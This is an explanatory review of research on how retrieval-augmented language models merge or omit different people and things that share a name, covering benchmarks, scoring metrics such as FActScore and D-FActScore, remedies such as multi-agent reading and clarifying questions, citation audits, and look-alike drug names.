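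The test has 36,098 questions about 102,624 entities, with an average of 2.9 answers per question. Of 100 questions the researchers checked, four had a wrong reference answer and two had a document that covered more than one namesake. Flaws in the test can therefore explain only a small part of the models' errors.

Each model answered from one correct document, from all the correct documents (up to five), from the correct documents topped up to five with search results, and from five search results alone. The table shows the percentage of words in the correct answers that appeared in the model's answer.

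| Model | One correct document | All correct documents | Correct documents plus search results | Search results only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 78.4 | 53.6 | 49.5 | 37.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 85.2 | 56.1 | 48.3 | 38.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 76.8 | 44.1 | 38.3 | 30.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.4 | 39.3 | 33.7 | 29.4 |
| GPT-4 | 85.5 | 63.2 | 50.9 | 41.0 |

All five models could find the answer in a single document, but they did much worse when documents about different entities with the same name appeared together. Length didn't cause the drop, because five documents came to only about 500 words. Larger models didn't always do better either, since Llama-2-13B scored below the smaller Llama-2 model in every column.

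Lee and colleagues also used a stricter score, which credits an answer only if it also includes the entity's full name. On that score GPT-4 fell from 81.6 to 47.3, a steeper drop than the one in the table. The comparison is a little unfair because the researchers accepted the shared name as identification when there was one document, but looked for the words that set each entity apart when there were several.

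The last two columns separate reading errors from search errors. In the third column, all the correct documents are still present, so GPT-4's 12-point loss comes from the extra passages around them. In the fourth column, the search found only 1.2 of the correct documents on average, fewer than half of those needed, so no model could have answered most of these questions completely.

### Merged answers and missing namesakes

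Unlike word counts, the five answer types help show whether a model blended two entities or forgot one. This table gives the percentage of answers of each type when the models had all the correct documents and a plain prompt.

| Model | Complete | Partial | Ambiguous | Merged | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 26.9 | 32.1 | 15.2 | 21.0 | 4.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.8 | 41.9 | 4.4 | 18.9 | 2.0 |
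| Llama-2-13B | 12.9 | 33.7 | 22.7 | 23.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.0 | 47.4 | 18.9 | 20.2 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4 | 38.9 | 25.0 | 12.0 | 21.0 | 3.1 |

Complete answers ranged from 7% to 39% across the five models, but the share of answers that merged namesakes was nearly the same for all of them. GPT-4 did best because it left out fewer namesakes, and it merged them exactly as often as Llama-2-7B did. Every model omitted namesakes more often than it merged them. Partial, ambiguous and missing answers together made up 40% of GPT-4's output and 73% of GPT-3.5's.

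A fifth is an approximate rate of entity conflation, because the software that sorted the answers only looked for the words of each correct answer and each full name. It would count the harmless reply about Judge Day's three possible birthplaces as merged. Conversely, it would count an answer that swapped Felix Grundy's dates with Joseph's as complete, since both names and both sets of dates are there.

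The researchers looked for such swaps and found none in the 600 answers they read themselves, which is good evidence that the models seldom swapped facts once they had named both entities. The models usually went wrong by leaving out the names. This fits the suspicion, left open by the Dick Hanley biography, that a model may connect each fact to the right man and still write as if there were only one.

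Merged answers also contained little invented material. On average, at least 84% of the words in each model's answers came from the documents it had received.

### All the George Washingtons

WhoQA, a test by Pham and colleagues, has 5,152 questions. The researchers grouped Wikipedia's entities by name, then used Wikidata to find properties that all the namesakes had, such as an occupation or a date of birth. They used templates to turn each property into a question like "What is George Washington's occupation?" Each question comes with one short passage per namesake, which states that namesake's answer. Two annotators checked 18,967 passages, and the researchers dropped any question with an incorrect passage. Questions have between two and eight different answers, and the researchers favoured those with many, so the test is probably harder than the typical case of two people sharing a name.

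They tested 11 models from 2024 or earlier. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of them.

| Model | One passage | All namesakes' passages | All passages, with a warning and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 97.8 | 83.8 | 86.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.2 | 72.4 | 71.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97.1 | 53.7 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 97.9 | 36.0 | 58.9 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 95.9 | 28.2 | 66.8 |
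| Gemma 1.1 7B | 91.8 | 12.7 | 34.4 |

Some of the drop is simple arithmetic. With one passage the model needs one answer, but with all of them it has to give every answer to score at all. Suppose a model reads each passage correctly 97.8% of the time and its errors are independent. On a question with five answers, the middle of the range, it would get them all right

0.978⁵ ≈ 89%

of the time. Llama 3 70B scored 83.8%, so the company of namesakes cost it only a few points beyond that. For Qwen1.5 72B the same sum gives 81%, and it scored 28.2%. Two models of about the same size, both nearly perfect on single passages, thus differed enormously in what they did with several.

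WhoQA's score can show that a model left out a namesake, but not that it merged several into one. The reply "George Washington was President of the US, a military officer, an inventor and a jazz trombonist" gets full marks because it contains every correct answer, even though it describes different men as one person. Llama 3 70B's score of 83.8% therefore doesn't show that it kept namesakes apart.

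Low-scoring models can also behave quite differently from one another. Pham and colleagues read up to 100 replies per model to questions on which it had missed every answer. GPT-3.5 gave no answer in 99% of these replies, and often explained that several people shared the name and asked which one the user meant. Gemma gave no answer in 92%, but said only that it lacked information. Qwen1.5 72B declined to answer in 8%, and often picked one person without mentioning the others. All three behaviours count as failures, although asking which person the user meant might be a reasonable reply.

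Without a warning, models did not consistently do worse when more entities shared a name. Six of the 11 models did better on questions with five or more answers than on questions with fewer, and four did worse. Pham and colleagues conclude that models tend to overlook small conflicts. The evidence for that is mixed, but it is plausible that models notice a shared name more easily when more entities have it.

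### Adding false documents and unequal evidence

AmbigDocs and WhoQA use accurate Wikipedia text and give each entity about the same amount of it. Web text is less accurate and less evenly spread across entities, so *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAMDocs, a dataset built from 500 AmbigDocs questions. Each question keeps one to three of its correct answers, and each answer has one to three supporting passages, found mostly by web search. The researchers then added to each question up to two passages of misinformation, made by replacing the right answer in a real passage with a wrong one, and up to two irrelevant or poor-quality passages. On average, a question has 2.2 valid answers and 5.5 passages, 3.8 of which support a valid answer.

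In their example, the question is what year Michael Jordan was born. One passage gives 1963 for the basketball player, and another gives 1956 for a Berkeley professor of the same name. An altered passage gives the basketball player's birth year as 1998, and a passage about his college career has no birth date. The model should answer with both 1963 and 1956 and reject 1998. All three years appear to conflict, so to tell a namesake's birth year from a false one, the model has to work out whom each passage is about.

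A response is counted as correct only if it includes every valid answer and none of the false ones. With all the passages in one prompt, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from late 2024, scored 54.2% on ordinary AmbigDocs questions and 32.6% on RAMDocs. Qwen2.5 72B scored 41.2% and 20.6%, and GPT-4o-mini scored 51.5% and 25.0%. This scoring also doesn't check whether the model matches each answer to the right entity. The prompt asks for a bare list such as "1963, 1956" and an explanation, which isn't scored, so RAMDocs too tests whether models find all the answers more than whether they merge entities.

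The researchers tested unequal evidence separately, using 200 questions with two valid answers each and no false or irrelevant passages. One answer always had a single supporting passage, and the other had between one and three. As the imbalance grew, Llama 3.3's score fell by up to 8%. Wang and colleagues think the model increasingly favoured the answer with more support and dropped the other. On the web, that would put obscure people at a further disadvantage, since fewer pages are about them.

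False passages lowered the score much more. It fell by 46% when the two valid answers had one passage each and the researchers added as many as three passages for a false one.

### Examples and warnings

The easiest remedy is to show the model examples of good answers. Lee and colleagues put two worked examples at the start of the prompt. One is about the location of the Griswold House, and its sample answer starts by stating that the passages mention two Griswold Houses, then gives each one's location next to its full name.

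With these examples, GPT-4's share of complete answers rose from 38.9% to 58.6%, while merged answers fell from 21.0% to 12.8% and ambiguous ones from 12.0% to 3.4%. No other model improved as much. Mistral-7B's complete answers rose from 32.8% to 43.5%, almost entirely because it gave fewer partial answers. It merged namesakes in 18.9% of answers with or without the examples. Llama-2-13B and GPT-3.5 also gave more complete answers and merged only slightly less, while Llama-2-7B got worse. The examples reduced omission in four of the five models but clearly reduced merging only in GPT-4.

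Perhaps GPT-4 could already tell the entities apart, and the examples only taught it that the researchers wanted full names. That format is still useful, because full names let readers see that there are two people.

The warning in WhoQA had the largest effect on models that did badly without it. Qwen1.5 72B went from 28.2% to 66.8%, while Llama 3 70B gained about two points and Llama 3 8B lost one. Pham and colleagues read the replies and found that the Llama 3 models already tried to give every answer. The new prompt contained examples as well as the warning, so the results don't show which helped.

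Every question in WhoQA involves namesakes, so the warning about them is always true. A real system would have to either give the warning with every question, even when it is false, or first check whether it applies. *DRAGged into Conflicts* tested the second approach on 458 questions with real Google results. The model first classified how the results were related, for example as a dispute, an outdated fact or several compatible answers, and then wrote its reply with that label in the prompt.

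For Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking switched on, the share of replies that handled the conflict appropriately rose from 68.3% to 76.6%. Hardly any of this gain would help with namesakes, because several valid answers to one ambiguous question count as compatible answers, and the share for that category stayed at 83.3%. Most of the improvement came from disputed opinions, where the share rose from 36.2% to 73.3%. When the researchers gave the model the correct label for compatible answers, the share in that category reached 94.7%. So the model could usually write such a reply, and its difficulty was recognising when one was needed.

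### One reader per document

Wang and colleagues propose a more elaborate remedy called MADAM-RAG, short for "Multi-agent Debate for Ambiguity and Misinformation in RAG". It prevents the documents from competing for the model's attention by giving each one its own reader. The readers are separate calls to the same language model, and the procedure has four steps:

1. Each reader receives the question and one document, and writes an answer with an explanation.
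2. A further call, the aggregator, reads all these replies. It lists the answers it considers valid and explains why.
3. Each reader sees its own document again, along with the aggregator's list and explanation, and keeps or changes its answer. The aggregator then writes a new list.
4. The debate ends when no reader changes its answer, or after three rounds. The aggregator's last list is the final answer.

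In the Michael Jordan example, the reader with the professor's page answers 1956 and adds that its document seems to be about a scientist. That remark allows the aggregator to accept two birth years. It rejects 1998 because the passage containing it describes the basketball player, whose birth year another reader has already given as 1963. The method depends on such remarks. If a passage contains only "he was born in 1956", its reader can't identify "he", and the aggregator can't reliably tell a namesake from a mistake.

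The table compares the percentage of correct answers on 1,000 AmbigDocs questions and on RAMDocs.

| Model and method | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no documents | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, all documents in one prompt | 54.2 | 32.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Astute RAG | 46.8 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MADAM-RAG | 58.2 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, all documents in one prompt | 41.2 | 20.6 |
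| Qwen2.5 72B, Astute RAG | 39.8 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MADAM-RAG | 52.7 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, all documents in one prompt | 51.5 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Astute RAG | 15.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, MADAM-RAG | 63.0 | 28.0 |

MADAM-RAG scores best with every model on both tests. The comparison with a single prompt is fair because that prompt also asked for every valid answer and included the Michael Jordan example. For Llama 3.3, though, the advantage is small. On RAMDocs it is nine questions out of 500, which could easily be chance.

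Astute RAG did worse than a single prompt in most of these tests because it was designed for sources that disagree about one entity. The model writes out relevant information from its training, sorts this and the retrieved documents into groups that agree, and chooses the most reliable answer. If the documents cover two Michael Jordans, it has to choose between two birth years that are both correct.

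Other methods that remove contradictions could have the same problem. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes a system that deletes the fewest claims needed for the rest to all be true together. If both Grundys appear only as "Senator Grundy", the system would probably have to delete one man's term of office. Using their full names would prevent the contradiction.

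MADAM-RAG's main drawback is its cost. With *n* documents and at most *T* rounds, the number of model calls is at most

(*n* + 1) × *T*

The average RAMDocs question has 5.53 documents, so three rounds take about 20 calls instead of one. Questions with the most documents have 12 and could need 39 calls. Each reader call processes only one document, so the amount of text grows less than the number of calls, but the user still waits for up to three rounds.

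Much of that computation may be unnecessary for namesakes. With the aggregator in place, going from one round to three on RAMDocs raised precision, the share of listed answers that were valid, only from 67.4% to 68.6%. Recall, the share of valid answers that were listed, fell slightly. The aggregator made a bigger difference, raising a combined score for precision and recall in the first round from 59.8, when the readers' replies were simply joined together, to 68.6. Debate did help on FaithEval, a test with false documents but only one right answer, where three rounds raised accuracy from 37.8% to 43.1%. If namesakes are the main concern, a system could probably stop after one round, which takes about six or seven calls.

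Later work also suggests that most of the benefit comes from reading each document separately, at least for weak models. *To Isolate or to Score?* (2026) found that separate reading raised accuracy by 36.3 points for a Llama model and 25.4 points for a Mistral model on questions with conflicting web evidence. Merely scoring the documents added at most 5.5 points for any model. Stronger models gained much less from separate reading, and most of the questions did not involve namesakes.

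*X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) adapts this approach, with one reader per document, to a Chinese-English version of RAMDocs. The pipeline did better than a single prompt, but the documents were so regular that fixed rules could extract every answer. When the researchers removed the obvious cues and made the text more natural, the pipeline did worse than a single prompt, mainly because it no longer reliably extracted the right answer from each document.

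### Asking which one the user means

A model can avoid conflating same-name entities by asking the user which one they mean. Models did far better on InteractComp when forced to ask clarifying questions, but few ask unprompted.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and included two versions of Claude 3.5, so all are now old. Most of them recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, but they nearly always gave an answer when simply asked for one. The Claude models asked clarifying questions most often, in up to about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions.

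Models asked clarifying questions even less often when they were given documents. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat relevant passages as a sign that the question can be answered. That inference is mistaken for namesakes, because passages about two different people are strong evidence that the question is unclear. The study also covers other kinds of ambiguity, such as a missing year, so its figures aren't specific to shared names.

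Instructing models to ask for clarification whenever a question seems ambiguous would also burden users with many pointless queries, because the same models often called clear questions ambiguous, especially when they had no documents. Training may work better than instructions. For *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), annotators wrote questions about, for example, the opening hours of "the park", to be answered from documents covering Wilder Ranch, Sampson and several other state parks. These parks have different names, but the system still has to find out which one the user means.

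At least one newer model asks for clarification much more readily. *Who Gets Named* (2026) examines when models with access to sources name individual people. In 66 of 105 attempts for Ireland, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to answer until the user cleared up an ambiguity. It did the same in 43 of 150 attempts for Poland, 31 of 150 for the Netherlands and none of 195 for the Baltic countries. Three other models answered anyway, sometimes about Ohio, presumably because Ohio also has a city called Dublin. Behaviour can therefore differ a lot between models and between questions, but these figures don't measure whether users would have found the interruption worthwhile.

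A clarifying question can only offer the namesakes that the search found. If the retriever finds two of three, a user looking for the third may pick the closest match. The tests described above also give systems little incentive to ask. WhoQA scores a request for clarification the same as a wrong answer.

### What 2026 has added

The most recent results on RAMDocs come from *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026), which tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, none of them among the leading models of 2026. The models scored between 14.0% and 21.6% when given the first five passages for each question, and between 14.2% and 22.8% when each model first rated the passages for relevance and kept the best five. Rating every passage three times tripled the number of calls and brought no reliable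 further gain.

These scores are lower than the 32.6% that Wang and colleagues reported for Llama 3.3, but the two studies used different prompts, and the newer study's standard prompt didn't ask for every answer. Of the 500 questions, 400 have more than one valid answer, so a model that always gives exactly one can't score above 20%. Most of the scores are close to that limit, which suggests that the models usually stopped at one answer. Asking Mistral-7B for every answer that the passages supported added only one to three points. The low scores therefore mainly reflect omitted answers, and are very weak evidence of how often these models merge people.

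If a question about "Senator Grundy" could refer to two different senators, passages about either one are relevant. Relevance ratings can therefore help filter out unrelated passages, but they can't show that the remaining ones are about two people.

*When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) gave five newer models the narrower task of deciding whether two mentions in sources on the Mongol world referred to the same historical person. Five of the pairs were different people with identical names. From the names alone, every model got all five pairs wrong. When given passages from the sources, with details such as dates, relatives and political setting, the models made no false matches, though one model, Sol, declined to decide on one pair. Five pairs are too few to estimate an error rate. The task also asked directly whether the two people were the same, whereas a user who asks when Senator Grundy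 served gives the model no hint that the name may belong to more than one person.

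## Why do factuality scores and citation checks miss merged answers?

Most factuality scores and citation checks test one statement at a time. A merged answer can pass because each statement is true of somebody with the right name, even if the statements describe different people. D-FActScore, a modified score from 2024, takes this into account. The large citation studies of 2025 and 2026 mostly don't, so their error rates are weak evidence of how often systems conflate people.

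### Two scores with the same assumption

FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. Software then looks for support for each fact in a source such as Wikipedia:

FActScore = atomic facts that the source supports / all atomic facts

*FActScore* tested its metric on biographies because they contain mostly specific, objective facts. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, notes that the metric measures only precision, so leaving facts out doesn't lower a text's score.

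Citation recall applies the same idea to the links in an answer. A sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited documents support it, and 0 otherwise:

citation recall = sentences that their own citations support / all sentences

Both formulas treat a text as true if each of its parts is true. The Dick Hanley biography is a counterexample. It combines a swimmer born in 1936 with a football coach who died in 1970, as if they were one man. Wikipedia supports every fact in it, so its FActScore is 100%.

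Looking up the two dates establishes only that somebody called Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and that somebody called Dick Hanley died in 1970. It doesn't follow that one man did both, as a reader of the biography would assume. Chiang and Lee point out that a checker that receives only the sentence "Dick Hanley passed away on December 16, 1970" has no information about whose biography it came from.

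Splitting the text into atomic facts can also hide a mix-up. In the sentence "Dick Hanley, a swimmer, died in 1970," each man's article supports one of the atomic facts, but neither supports the whole sentence. Citation recall tests whole sentences, so it is more likely to catch the error. However, it won't help if the writer puts the conflicting details in separate sentences, or if the sentence cites both articles and the checker accepts half of it from each.

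FActScore works better when the evaluator already knows whom the text is about. *It's All Training* (2026) used it to test models on 500 subjects and checked each fact only against the subject's own Wikipedia article. A fact that is true only of a namesake would then count as unsupported. *TriQua* (2026), a newer score that keeps qualifying details attached to each fact, used 157 biographies of people with known Wikipedia articles. Evaluators can't check facts this way when the question gives only an ambiguous name and the evidence covers several people who share it.

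Another option is to rewrite each fact to make sense on its own, as *DnDScore* (2024) does. "Dick Hanley died in 1970" might become "Dick Hanley, the swimmer, died in 1970", which a checker could reject. But this only helps if the rewriting adds the detail that conflicts with the fact. *DnDScore* used existing biographies of people ranging from very obscure to very famous. These people weren't chosen for having shared names, so their biographies are a poor test of this idea.

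### Checking each person against one page

Chiang and Lee's own remedy is D-FActScore, short for Disambig-FActScore. It has four steps:

1. Split the text into atomic facts.
2. Group the facts that a reader with no outside knowledge would take to be about the same individual.
3. Link each group to one real entity, the one whose page best matches the facts in the group.
4. Check every fact in the group against that entity's page alone.

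The score is the share of all facts that pass:

D-FActScore = Σ (facts in each group that its entity's page supports) / all atomic facts

Suppose a biography contains ten facts, six true only of person A and four true only of person B, but reads as if it were about one person. FActScore counts a fact as supported if either person's page supports it, so the biography scores 100%. D-FActScore puts all ten facts in one group and assigns the group to A, whose page supports more of them, so the score is 60%. If the text had introduced A and B separately and given each the right facts, D-FActScore would have checked two groups, each against the right person's page, and the score would be 100%.

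The biography that blends three people named John Hemmings scores 100% on FActScore but 71% on D-FActScore. The text that keeps the two people named Joseph F. Smith apart scores 87% on both.

D-FActScore counts misplaced facts but doesn't weigh the harm they do. If 19 facts belong to A and the twentieth is B's criminal conviction, the biography still scores 95%. A biography that is entirely about the football coach scores 100%, even if the user meant the swimmer. When models in Chiang and Lee's study wrote about only one of the namesakes in the retrieved passages, they chose the one with the most Wikipedia page views 45% to 55% of the time, so a user who wanted the best-known person would often have got an accurate biography of somebody else.

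The score also requires a separate source for each entity. Wikipedia provides this. On the open web, software would first have to sort the documents by person, and sorting mistakes would distort the score.

### The scores of 300 biographies

Chiang and Lee built their dataset, AmbigBio, from 500 names on Wikipedia's disambiguation pages. An average of 4.6 entities shared each name, and the five passages that a model received covered about 2.2 of them. Three paid fact-checkers rated 300 of the biographies that models wrote from these passages, 100 from each of three models, with about 21 facts per biography. The researchers also had OpenAI models score the same biographies.

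| Model | FActScore, human | D-FActScore, human | FActScore, automatic | D-FActScore, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, March 2023 version) | 98.3 | 92.1 | 98.7 | 96.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 95.3 | 86.4 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9 | 83.2 | 95.8 | 88.5 |

The human raters judged that Llama's biographies contained facts about 1.7 people on average but read as if they described only one. ChatGPT's biographies contained facts about 2.3 people on average and read as if they described 2.2, so ChatGPT usually kept namesakes apart.

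Chiang and Lee interpret the gap between FActScore and D-FActScore as a model's tendency to mix people up. That is mostly right, but part of the gap could come from how the raters checked facts. They accepted a fact for FActScore if any Wikipedia page supported it, whereas for D-FActScore they used only one person's page. A true fact that appears only on another page, such as a football club's, would lower D-FActScore even if the model had not mixed anyone up.

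In the human evaluation, Llama also scores 2.9 points higher than Tulu on FActScore but 4.8 points lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee read the biographies and found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which kept the individual facts accurate. Tulu copied less but separated namesakes better. Someone choosing by FActScore would therefore pick the model that misleads readers more about people who share a name.

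The automatic scores are weaker evidence for this reversal. On the same 300 biographies, Tulu already leads by half a point on FActScore, so the order doesn't change. On all 500 names, the order does change with the study's standard prompt, but Llama leads by only 0.4 points on FActScore. With different examples in the prompt, Tulu leads on both scores.

Automatic scoring also underestimates the problem. It gives D-FActScores 4 to 8 points higher than human raters do, and it shrinks Llama's gap between the two scores from 16.4 points to 8.9. The software counted the people in each text almost exactly as the human raters did, so the main difficulty probably wasn't grouping the facts. More likely, the model that checked the facts accepted too many of them. The human scores aren't exact either, because two raters agreed on only 74% to 85% of individual facts, depending on the model.

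All the models in the study date from 2023, and nobody appears to have published D-FActScores for models from 2025 or 2026. We therefore can't use Llama's 78.4 to judge current systems. But FActScore's flaw doesn't depend on which model writes the text.

The evidence against citation recall is more theoretical. Chiang and Lee's argument rests on the definition of the score and is sound, but they couldn't show how often citation recall fails in this way. The five models they tested on all 500 names had citation recalls of only 55% to 73%, so the researchers had no examples of biographies that scored very well on citations but were false because of a mix-up.

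### A score that requires full names

The stricter of the two scores for AmbigDocs is entity-answer recall. For each correct answer, software calculates the share of its words that appear in the model's reply. It does the same for the entity's full name, ignoring any words that the namesakes have in common, then multiplies the two shares. With *m* correct answers, the score is

entity-answer recall = (1/*m*) × Σ (share of answer words found × share of name words found)

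A reply that attributes both terms of office to one "Senator Grundy" scores 0 because it contains both answers but neither "Felix" nor "Joseph R." This is an advantage over FActScore, which would give that reply full marks. But a refusal to answer also scores 0, so the average score can't measure how often a model merges people.

Lee and colleagues therefore use a separate rule to sort replies into their five types. A correct answer counts as named if the reply contains at least one of its words and at least one distinguishing word of the entity's name. It counts as unnamed if the reply contains at least two of its words and no distinguishing word of the name. For answers of one or two words, one word is enough. If *p* answers are named and *u* are unnamed, the type follows:

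| Type | Condition |
|---|---|
| Complete | *p* = *m* |
| Partial | *p* is at least 1 but less than *m*, and *u* = 0 |
| Ambiguous | *p* = 0 and *u* = 1 |
| None | *p* = 0 and *u* = 0 |
| Merged | Any other combination |

The rule is crude, but its results match human judgement well. On 500 replies, agreement between the software and a human was 0.83, compared with 0.85 between two humans, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the errors came from plurals and from spelling variants such as "organisation" and "organization".

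Like the rule, entity-answer recall can't detect swapped answers. A reply that gives each Grundy the other's dates still contains every expected word, so it scores

½ × (1 × 1 + 1 × 1) = 1

Lee and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in a footnote.

FActScore would catch the swap because Wikipedia doesn't support the claim that Felix Grundy served in 1929. The table compares the scores for four possible replies, treating each term of office as one atomic fact.

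| Reply | FActScore | D-FActScore | Entity-answer recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both senators, right dates | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One "Senator Grundy" with both terms | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Both senators, dates swapped | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Felix only, right dates | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Checking for contradictions doesn't establish which person each fact describes. *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (González and Díaz, 2026) describes software that stores each fact as an entity, a property and a value. It converts names to lower case and reports a conflict if two documents give different values for the same property of the same name. Accurate pages about two people named Dick Hanley would presumably cause a false alarm if they gave different birth dates. Combining one man's birth in 1936 with the other's death in 1970 would cause no alarm,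 because birth and death are different properties. González and Díaz didn't test namesakes, but both outcomes follow from their matching rule.

Automatic checkers can also confuse entities. *ConflictScore* (2026) uses a language model to decide whether documents support or contradict a claim. Of 50 errors examined, 5 came from an ambiguous or mismatched entity, while 28 came from mistakes in the reference labels.

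### Wrong document or wrong entity?

A citation to a document about the wrong entity is harder to catch than a citation to an irrelevant document, which a checker can see doesn't support the claim. If a biography of the swimmer Dick Hanley says "Dick Hanley died in 1970" and links to the article about the football coach of the same name, a checker with only that sentence and the article will accept the citation.

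Citations often point to the wrong document even when the links are genuine. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) examined 4,863 citations from three open-weight models that could search biomedical databases. Only 0.7% pointed to papers that don't exist. Of the real papers, 15.9% didn't support the claim according to one language-model judge, and 10.6% according to another. In one case, a model gave a roughly correct figure for the efficacy of an mRNA vaccine but cited an eye study that never mentions vaccines. The judges read only titles and abstracts, though a check of 149 full papers gave a similar rate of 16.1%. In a small preliminary check, people without medical expertise flagged fewer citations than the language-model judges did, so the true rate remains uncertain.

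Some of these wrong papers may have been about the wrong disease or drug. If the claim names one drug and the paper studies another, the judge should reject the citation. Such audits can therefore detect some conflation of things with different names, but the published rate combines it with other errors, such as the eye study.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested public AI search products with 303 questions in August 2025. It compared each statement with every source the product listed, whether or not the statement cited it. This showed when a product had found a supporting page but cited a different one, which happened often with ordinary AI search engines. Among the deep research products, 79% of GPT-5's citations supported their statements, compared with 58% of Perplexity's. For Gemini, the paper gives 50% in one place and 40% in another. The figure for GPT-5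 with ordinary web search was 31%.

The same study counts a statement as supported if any listed source backs it. When people share a name, this test becomes more lenient as the list grows, because a page about any of them can support the statement.

Longer searches may also lead to more citation errors. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on research questions. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. When they raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest, plausibly, that models with more passages to combine are more likely to attribute facts to the wrong source or conflate facts from several sources, but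 they didn't classify the errors, so the experiment doesn't confirm this.

The method may also have caused some of the failures. If a passage had one citation at the end, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it. Models often cite this way, but the software could also have linked a sentence to a page that was never meant to support it.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open-source deep research systems, in which several models search, take notes and write the report. Citation recall in the final reports was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. Unsupported content, which the researchers distinguished from claims with missing or incomplete citations, made up about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports and 95% in those of TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model.

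Combining documents led to many more mistakes than handling them one at a time. In AI-Q, 3.8% of excerpts from single documents had a mistake, compared with 62.0% of sampled sentences from summaries of everything a search had returned. Some of this difference arises because copying is easier than summarising, but MS-Agent's summaries of single documents had mistakes in only 0.9% of sampled sentences. In a separate test of 50 questions, giving AI-Q's final writer the excerpts instead of notes raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7%, a gain not much larger than the margin of error.

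Hirsch and colleagues' check can still miss a conflated sentence. It collects excerpts from a writer's inputs and tests whether together they support the sentence. Two excerpts, one about each Dick Hanley, could together support "Dick Hanley (1936–1970)" unless the judge noticed that they described different men.

Models can answer correctly but cite the wrong evidence, and this happens more often when several documents are needed. *CiteVQA* (2026) asks models to answer questions about documents and point to the exact part that contains the evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 68.9% of the correct evidence with one document but 55.3% when the evidence was in several, although models' answer accuracy stayed fairly stable.

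These percentages aren't comparable with one another. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* quotes citation accuracies of 78% for OpenAI's deep research agent and 94% for Claude with search on one benchmark, but a citation quality of only 65% for the best system on another. The questions, the systems and the scoring rules all differ. What each method can detect is easier to compare:

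| Method | What it compares | Can it detect a wrong document? | Can it detect a namesake's document? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Each statement with every listed source | Yes, even if another listed source was right | Only if the statement itself identifies the person |
| Jeong | Each claim with the cited paper | Yes | Only if the claim itself identifies the person |
| Onweller and colleagues | Each claim with the linked page | Yes, but not separately from invented claims | Only if the claim itself identifies the person |
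| Hirsch and colleagues | Each sentence with the writer's inputs and their citations | Yes, separately from unsupported content | Only if the sentence or excerpts reveal the mismatch |
| *CiteVQA* | The cited evidence with the known correct evidence | Yes | Yes, but only as wrong evidence |
| D-FActScore | Each group of facts with one entity's page | No, it ignores citations | It detects the namesake's facts, whatever the citation |

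A checker can identify conflation directly by comparing wrong answers with the facts of similar entities. *GT-FENG* (2026) did this for nine models' answers about state unemployment insurance and Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. At first, 575 wrong answers about Medicaid matched a value from another state and nothing else in the reference data. After the researchers added more reference values, that number fell to 325. For unemployment insurance, it fell from 239 to 173.

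Many apparent mix-ups between states therefore had another possible explanation. Some of the wrong Medicaid answers seem connected to the right state's own records, which would make them a different kind of error. The remaining matches don't prove conflation either, because several states can share a value and a model may repeat the same wrong number no matter which state it is asked about.

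## How do drugs, diseases and patients get confused?

Medicine has many similar names and similarly worded records, so entity conflation should be a serious risk there, but few studies have measured it directly. The only clear count is for patients, from a small 2026 test in which a model wrote X-ray reports with other patients' reports in its prompt. Most of the reports it wrote contained an unsupported finding that also appeared in one of the other patients' reports. For diseases, there are examples from real search answers but no count. The evidence on drugs comes mainly from questions about single names, which models mostly answered without any documents.

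### Drugs with similar names

People confused drugs long before language models did. Pharmacists call easily confused names "look-alike, sound-alike", such as hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, and hydroxyzine, an antihistamine. According to MDedge's *Drug name confusion*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, launched a list of such pairs in 2008 and later added more than 80 pairs in one update. ISMP's *List of Confused Drug Names* (2023) draws on its safety newsletters and on a list of similar names from ISMP and the US Food and Drug Administration. It prints some names in "tall man" letters, which capitalise the part that differs, as in hydrALAZINE and hydrOXYzine.

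The list doesn't show how often people confuse each pair of drug names. *Linguistic Analysis of Generic-Generic Drug Name Pairs Prone to Wrong-Drug Errors* notes that published reports of wrong-drug errors are often anecdotal.

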